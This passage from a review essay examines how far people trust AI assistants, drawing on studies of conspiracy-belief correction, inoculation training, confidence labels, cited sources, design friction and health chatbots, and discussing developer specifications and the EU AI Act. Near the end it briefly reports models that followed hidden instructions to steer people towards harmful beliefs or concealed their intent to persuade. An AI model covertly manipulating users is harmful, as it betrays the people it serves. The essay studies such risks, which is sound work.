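When the AI disagreed with people, it was right more often than wrong. In every 100 decisions, people rejected about 14 correct suggestions that would have fixed a mistake, and accepted about 3 wrong ones that created a mistake. People showed the same reluctance in all ten datasets, including those in which dermatologists judged skin lesions and doctors looked for lesions during colonoscopies. In these disagreements, people were poor at telling good advice from bad (*d′* of about 0.43) and leaned strongly towards ignoring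 both (*c* of about 0.63), as calculated from the averages.

Lower trust would have made this worse in some of the tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that simply taking more of its advice would have helped these people a great deal. When people judged whether a reviewer liked a book, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. In that task, only getting better at telling good advice from bad could have improved the results much. In general, people do better when they lean towards accepting advice from a system that is more accurate than they are, and towards rejecting advice from one that is less accurate.

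These systems mostly gave a verdict or a probability, and a chatbot that explains its answers fluently may be harder to ignore. People also compared the advice with a judgement they had already made and were probably attached to, whereas many chatbot users ask before they have formed any view.

Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. Pyae contrasts it with algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, for example when they predict numbers. People show both tendencies, and which one they show seems to depend more on recent errors than on any fixed attitude to machines. Lessons built around a chatbot's worst failures therefore need care, because they show people the kind of mistake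 that can set off aversion.

### Corrections that people have to believe

Some benefits of talking to an assistant depend on people changing their minds. The best-studied example is belief in conspiracy theories, which often persists after people read a correction.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model summarised the belief in one statement, and the person rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Most participants then discussed the belief with the model, which answered their particular reasons with counterevidence. After the discussion, they rated the statement again.

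The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works. Belief fell about as much when:

- the model aimed to inform people instead of persuading them
- its replies were half as long
- the researchers presented the exchange as a debate
- people got a single tailored message with no conversation

The only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the model to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

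When conversations with an AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, most of the effect seems to come from the evidence, and people don't seem to need to see the AI as a neutral authority. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these conversations worked even when people thought the AI was a human. For beliefs about health, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI.

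The benefit was still larger among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that belief fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust in AI, 14.1 among those with average trust and 17.4 among those with high trust. They measured trust before the conversation, so a convincing chatbot could not have raised the trust scores. But people with low trust may differ in other ways, so the figures don't prove that lowering someone's trust would shrink the benefit. Even the low-trust group got about three-fifths of the benefit that the high-trust group did.

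### Warnings that weaken good persuasion

In one condition of *Just the Facts*, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief in a conspiracy theory still fell about as much as it did without the notice. In the political experiments, by contrast, warnings halved a chatbot's influence.

One possible reason is that political questions often have reasonable arguments on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few good ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* suggests that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. The wording may also matter, because the political warning said that a model may give biased or selective information, which is a reason to doubt its evidence. Also, only 132 people saw the notice in the conspiracy experiment. Costello and colleagues had planned for groups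 of about 150 to give them a good chance of detecting a halved effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a smaller reduction with economic beliefs. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six points, such as whether rent control has its claimed benefits or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view in three exchanges.

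Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. In the strongest version, Democrats also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

| | No warning | Strongest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
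| Strong believers who fully reversed their view | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). People who saw it wrote more and argued more, much like those who saw an intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Those who saw the warning also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general, and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

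People could reasonably dispute the economists on some of these points, but the warning gave them no reason to, because it was about the model's politics and did not mention rent or taxes. It weakened a truthful correction by making people suspicious of the source. People who saw a milder notice, which mentioned biases that AI companies try to correct but named no party, were significantly easier to persuade than those who saw either party warning.

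Believing an AI's correction also has limited benefits, as the title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) indicates. A person who gives up a false belief because an AI argued well may be no better at judging the next claim alone.

### When training raised doubts about true news

Misinformation researchers faced the same problem years before chatbots became common. In early studies, players of the online game *Bad News* became better at spotting false posts, but researchers paid little attention to how players judged true ones. In a 2020 experiment, for example, Basol and colleagues asked people to rate 18 false posts and only 3 true ones.

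*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used signal detection methods to reanalyse earlier studies of games meant to help people spot fake news. It found that players became more inclined to call any news false but no better at telling true from false.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2020 experiment four times, with 353 Canadian students in all. The experiments used 24 false posts and 8 true ones, and a comparison group played Tetris. After playing *Bad News*, students believed the false posts less (*d* = 0.58), as in the original experiment, but they also believed the true posts less, by nearly as much (*d* = 0.51). Their ability to tell true posts from false ones did not change detectably.

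Other kinds of training have had the same side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed fact-checks, tips on spotting fake news, or news reports about misinformation to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. The researchers also tested alternatives designed to avoid this, such as tips on recognising biased reporting, but these did no better. In Hong Kong the effects were not statistically significant. In the United States, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared a week later.

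Hoes and colleagues point out that most of what people see in the media is true, so extra doubt about everything does more harm than good. The same argument applies to an assistant that is right nine times in ten.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

Researchers who develop these games and videos dispute the claim that this training only makes people more suspicious. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, but not more suspicious overall.

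This is much more evidence than the studies of *Bad News* alone provide, but Stafford notes that all 33 experiments came from the researchers' own group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more experiments like them would not remove it.

Another large analysis found the opposite. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment, and it didn't make them more likely to call information false. This fits the puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which people were much better at telling right advice from wrong when they received both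 money and feedback. The two large analyses used different sets of experiments, and nobody has explained why their results conflict.

Some of the extra suspicion could come from the way researchers test people. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says this can happen when a study contains more false items than true ones. In the experiments by Graham and colleagues, three-quarters of the posts were false, so the students had reason to be suspicious. The mix of posts could have strengthened the effect of the game, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Tetris players rated the same posts and lost much less confidence in them.

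The side effect may also depend on how the training is designed:

- Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that players became more discerning when the games included exercises with feedback.
- *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short tips helped people recognise AI-generated images without making them doubt real ones. In an earlier study, repeated training had made people call more images fake, perhaps because it never showed them any real ones.
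- Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people 13 groups of persuasion tactics and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 749 Americans each rated how believable they found 20 claims, 13 of which were false and written by AI. Belief in the true claims was almost the same in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09 on a seven-point scale. The lesson with the reminder widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by an average of 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80) for claims about unfamiliar topics and hardly changed for familiar ones.

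People who learned the tactics without the reminder kept believing true claims just as well, so that result can't be attributed to the reminder. But the experiment shows that people can learn about manipulation without becoming cynical. Many lessons about chatbots have concentrated on failures, as the Estonian text did with its screenshots of errors. In the French workshop, pupils also saw which questions got good answers, and afterwards they were about as willing as untrained pupils to use a good question. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons describe the tasks a chatbot does reliably as well as those it fails at.

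### How much distrust is reasonable

The case for lowering trust is strongest when an assistant works against its user. People who resist a chatbot's political persuasion lose little if the other side has equally good arguments, and those who resist a disguised sales pitch may save money. A warning can make people more resistant without making them more discerning, though Orchinik and Rand want future work to improve discernment rather than increase general scepticism. The benefit of resistance disappears when a health service or charity uses the same technology honestly. Disclosure can also hurt honest campaigns, since it increased support for penalising the organisation behind the chatbot.

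Calibrated trust, the goal that Lee and See set out, avoids this waste in principle. Most people can't tell good answers from bad ones very well, as the low *d′* figures show, but calibration doesn't require them to spot each error. A user who knows that an assistant translates well and invents legal cases can accept the translation and look up the cases. This requires reliable, current information about where the assistant fails, which few users have.

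Some people would go further and distrust assistants by default in certain subjects, whatever their average accuracy. Komissarov's traffic lights work this way, with a red light for a clause in a legal contract. The sums can support this even for a very good assistant. Suppose that 2% of its answers about drug doses are wrong and the user has no way of telling which. Accepting them unchecked is a mistake if a wrong dose is more than 49 times as bad as the trouble of checking a right one:

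0.98 / 0.02 = 49

A dangerous overdose is easily 49 times as bad as having to call a pharmacist, but a poor dinner suggestion is nowhere near 49 times as bad as spending time looking for another recipe.

Distrusting a chatbot by default makes sense when it leads the user to check the answer. If the user ignores the answer instead, they lose the benefit of any good advice in it. For someone with a sick child, no pharmacy open and no doctor to call, that loss could be greater than the risk of believing the chatbot.

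## Ways to curb misplaced trust and keep the assistant useful

Someone who distrusts an assistant on drug doses has to check every dose. If the assistant marked its doubtful answers, the user could skip most of those checks. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and puts a warning on 50, including 16 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 50 catches 16 of the 20 errors with a twentieth of the effort, leaving 4 errors among the other 950 answers.

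A marker like this changes how people treat a particular answer, whatever they think of assistants in general. Researchers have tested several similar measures, though none sorts answers as clearly.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, given as a percentage or in words such as "high confidence". Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. But scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone find the wrong answers, as when an assistant that is right 70% of the time puts "70%" on every answer.

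Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on half the puzzles and was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was reversed.

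The published odds indicate that people tended to follow the confidence labels. When people first got a puzzle wrong and the AI was right, about 35% still ended up wrong with a high-confidence label, compared with about 86% with a low-confidence label. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, about 32% gave up their right answer with a high-confidence label, compared with about 12% with a low-confidence label.

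Labels like these can therefore improve discernment, but only if they are accurate. The experiment had no group that saw advice without labels, so we can't tell from it how much accurate labels help. The accurate and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

Users can't easily tell when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which of three US cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the average score matched the AI's accuracy, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 points when it was too low. Only about a quarter of the people with misleading scores noticed.

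In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with misleading scores now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and they were no more accurate than people who hadn't been told. They also trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

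Many general lessons about AI produce the same trade-off. Correcting the scores would avoid it, because users wouldn't have to learn how to discount them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with AI errors and describes a study in which matching a language model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right.

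### Sources and visible contradictions

A link lets users check a claim without searching for a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, along with a response to each question from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

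| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often looked more plausible than the truth. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. When sources were included, people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

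Even with sources alone, people followed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people got 37.0% of the questions right if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cites pages that don't support its claims might gain the extra credibility without giving users a useful way to check its answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident in their answers even when Theta was wrong.

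Some of Theta's explanations also contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. But only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't added them deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

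Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight contradictions for users. People don't need to know the subject to see that two statements can't both be true. However, highlighting contradictions doesn't protect them against an error that is consistent throughout.

### Three measures compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three measures in an experiment with 400 US adults. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

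A control group saw the advice as the model had written it. The others saw one of these versions:

- the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it
- the same advice with red or pink highlighting on words the model had been less certain of when generating them
- advice that argued for an answer, or gave the steps of a calculation, without stating the result

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

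| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three measures reduced over-reliance in this study. Highlighting and unstated answers also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, though those changes were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the acceptance rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice (1.62 compared with 1.17, p = .04).

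A fixed disclaimer did best, which is surprising because a small warning icon and a notice about data quality had no detectable effect on trust in earlier experiments. Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. The disclaimer may have worked better here because people had already chosen an answer and could compare it with the advice. But the result could also be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and the disclaimer did not detectably improve discernment on the jars.

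In the jar task, leaving out the final figure mostly made people use the advice less. When the advice would have improved their estimate, 67% moved towards it at all, compared with 91% of the control group. When it wouldn't have, 57% did, compared with 85%. People who had to finish the calculation themselves often didn't, whether or not the advice was good.

Highlighting low-probability words does not reliably flag errors. A word in a true statement can have low probability because other wordings would also fit, and every word of a false statement can have high probability. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

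Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures can reduce over-reliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance. None of the three measures significantly changed how many logic questions people got right in the end. Across all the groups, the AI's advice raised accuracy from 36.0% to 46.1%. People would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

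### Making people stop and think

Leaving out the answer is an example of friction, a deliberate obstacle that slows people down. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users write at least 20 words before they got a reply. Another made them draft their own response first, and a third hid the reply unless they held down four keys at once.

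All six obstacles increased workload and the time taken, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero did not test whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. They found that the same obstacle could help one person and hinder another, depending on how they worked. Obstacles were more useful when they kept people thinking about the task than when people spent their effort working around the interface.

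Asking users to commit to an answer before they see the assistant's is a simple way to direct that effort. In the Columbia DBMI account, doctors resisted AI errors better when they had formed their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. But answering first doesn't guarantee good judgement. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did so, and the control group still changed their answers to match more than half of the wrong advice on the logic questions. Answering first is also little help to people who don't know enough to form a sound answer, such as a patient who knows nothing about a drug.

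Friction is also easier to justify when a mistake could do serious harm. Few people would accept a compulsory check, like one version of the Penn State verification button, before every recipe, but a product could require one only before a user acts on a drug dose or lets an agent delete files. This requires knowing where errors are likely or dangerous, and sharing that information with users can help them directly. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately across three kinds of task.

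### Advice in the health department's voice

The largest improvement in discernment comes from a small study in rural India, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026). The researchers interviewed 61 community health workers in Rajasthan, women who advise local families on matters such as pregnancy and vaccination. They showed the women pictures of chatbot conversations and asked whether they would follow the advice. The researchers had designed half of the answers to be wrong.

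The chatbots gave the same advice in four styles. One was neutral, one described what most local health workers do, one told a story about a named colleague, and one displayed the health department's emblem and used phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". The table shows the results for routine questions with clear answers, such as when to give a baby the tuberculosis vaccine. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

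| Voice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) |
| What most colleagues do | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) |
| A colleague's story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |
| All four together | 50 of 59 (84.7%) | 37 of 63 (58.7%) |

The overall figures of 84.7% and 58.7% include the health department's voice, so the neutral chatbot is the better comparison. The 9.1% figure is based on one acceptance out of 11, and a rough calculation puts the true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 40%.

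The result held up on harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. When the chatbot used the department's voice, workers followed 16 of 18 right answers and 1 of 14 wrong ones. Across both kinds of question, they followed 2 of 25 wrong answers in that voice, compared with 18 of 33 from the neutral chatbot. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, each set had only five questions, and they were not perfectly balanced across the voices, so some of the errors in the department's voice may have been easier to spot.

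The department's voice attributed both right and wrong answers to official guidelines, so it gave workers no information about whether an answer was accurate. Wadhwa and colleagues think the formal tone made workers pause and compare the advice with their training, although the attribution might have been expected to make wrong answers more convincing. One worker who already knew the right answer said she noticed the mistake because the official style made her stop and compare the advice with what she knew.

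If that is the reason, the effect depends on knowing the guidelines. Members of the public who had never read them might obey the official voice, and a fraudster could copy the emblem. The workers also liked this chatbot least. They preferred it in 18.0% of its comparisons with the others, while they preferred the one that told colleagues' stories in 86.9% of its comparisons. A safer chatbot does little good if people choose the friendlier one, and these workers followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers that came with a colleague's story.

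Wadhwa and colleagues suggest combining the two voices, or switching to the formal one when a worker is about to act. They have not tested either idea, and a real conversation may affect people differently from a picture of one.

### Checking without distrust

Pyae argues that people can trust a chatbot and still check its answers. An accountant does the same with a trusted colleague's figures, because checking is part of the job. Pyae's survey found no detectable link between trust and checking, and some people described doing both. One wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot if they had given it all the necessary data, but "always check the response".

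In the survey, 68.0% of respondents said they always verify factual content and 51.6% said they always verify numbers, but only 36.6% said the same of creative ideas. Being selective in this way is roughly right, since a made-up reference does more damage in an essay than an odd suggestion does in a brainstorm.

A checking routine improves discernment only if the check is a good one. In the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues, searching the web often led people to the same error the chatbot had made. Pyae's evidence is self-reported, and nobody has yet shown that teaching such a routine changes what people do. When he asked participants what would make them confident without double-checking, they most often asked for sources, which would also make checking quicker.

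### What developers say they aim for

Users need less protection from misplaced trust if the assistant is honest about its limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have. It accepts that people will depend on AI, much as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but says this trust should depend on whether the AI deserves it. It considers reliance acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude is not supposed to flatter people or encourage dependence that doesn't serve them.

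OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asks models to express uncertainty when it matters and ranks a confident wrong answer below a hedged one. It also tells models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting users' relationships with other people and not encouraging emotional dependence on the assistant.

These aims come close to calibrated trust, but they are intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Critics writing for Lawfare, a site on law and security, object that the constitution encourages people to think of Claude as having a human moral character. They argue that this affects how responsibility is divided and why users may be encouraged to trust the model. Their concern fits the evidence that human-likeness is associated with higher trust.

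Both companies also sell their models to other businesses, which write their own instructions. Anthropic's constitution lets these businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against its users. Having such limits doesn't guarantee that a developer enforces them well. In the DISARM experiment, a Google model followed secret instructions to steer people towards harmful beliefs, and in the label experiment, an OpenAI model argued for policies while hiding that it was trying to persuade.

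### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Three of its articles bear on over-trust:

- Article 4 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and others operating the systems for them have enough AI literacy. It has applied since February 2025.
- Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to override it.
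- Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Its starting date was August 2026.

Article 14 was also due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed replacing the companies' duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

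None of the three articles does much to protect someone who asks a general chatbot for advice at home. Article 4 covers the company's staff but not its customers, and most everyday chatbot use is not high-risk. Article 50 does protect the public, but in the label experiment, telling people they were talking to an AI made no practical difference to how much it persuaded them. The notice that did help also told them what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of, which Article 50 doesn't require.

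Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably not cover AI that steers a shopper towards a sponsored novel.

### Who should carry the burden

Teaching users to protect themselves can leave companies with too little responsibility. A developer can measure how often its assistant is wrong and fix a fault for everyone at once, while each user has to be taught and has to remember the lesson. *VizCopilot* (2025), a paper on workplace chatbots, argues that many chatbots already demand more monitoring than people can keep up in everyday use. A company that adds a line telling users to check everything gives them a job that few can do well. Most people in F-Secure's survey accepted that job as theirs, but far fewer said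 they did it regularly.

Courts don't always accept this division of labour. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues note that a tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also penalised lawyers who filed citations invented by AI, holding them responsible for not checking. The duty to check is reasonable for a lawyer, who is trained and paid to do it, but harder to defend for a patient who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't judge the answer themselves.

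Improving the assistant is not enough either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used advanced language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do. The participants did worse than the models alone and no better than people using their usual resources. An assistant capable of giving the right answer can still fail if a user leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply, so developers need to test it with the people who will use it.

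Design can do even less when the company behind the chatbot wants to mislead. The company controls the confidence scores, links and warnings, so it could inflate the scores, cite only favourable pages or choose a friendly colleague's voice because people question it less. Sabour and colleagues found that a hidden instruction can be enough to steer people towards harmful choices.

Users need some protection that the deployer can't switch off, such as knowing that a chatbot may have been set up to sell or persuade. That knowledge has limits, because users can't see the hidden instructions or find out how a company ranks its recommendations. Regulators and independent auditors could demand that information, which a company with something to hide has little reason to volunteer.
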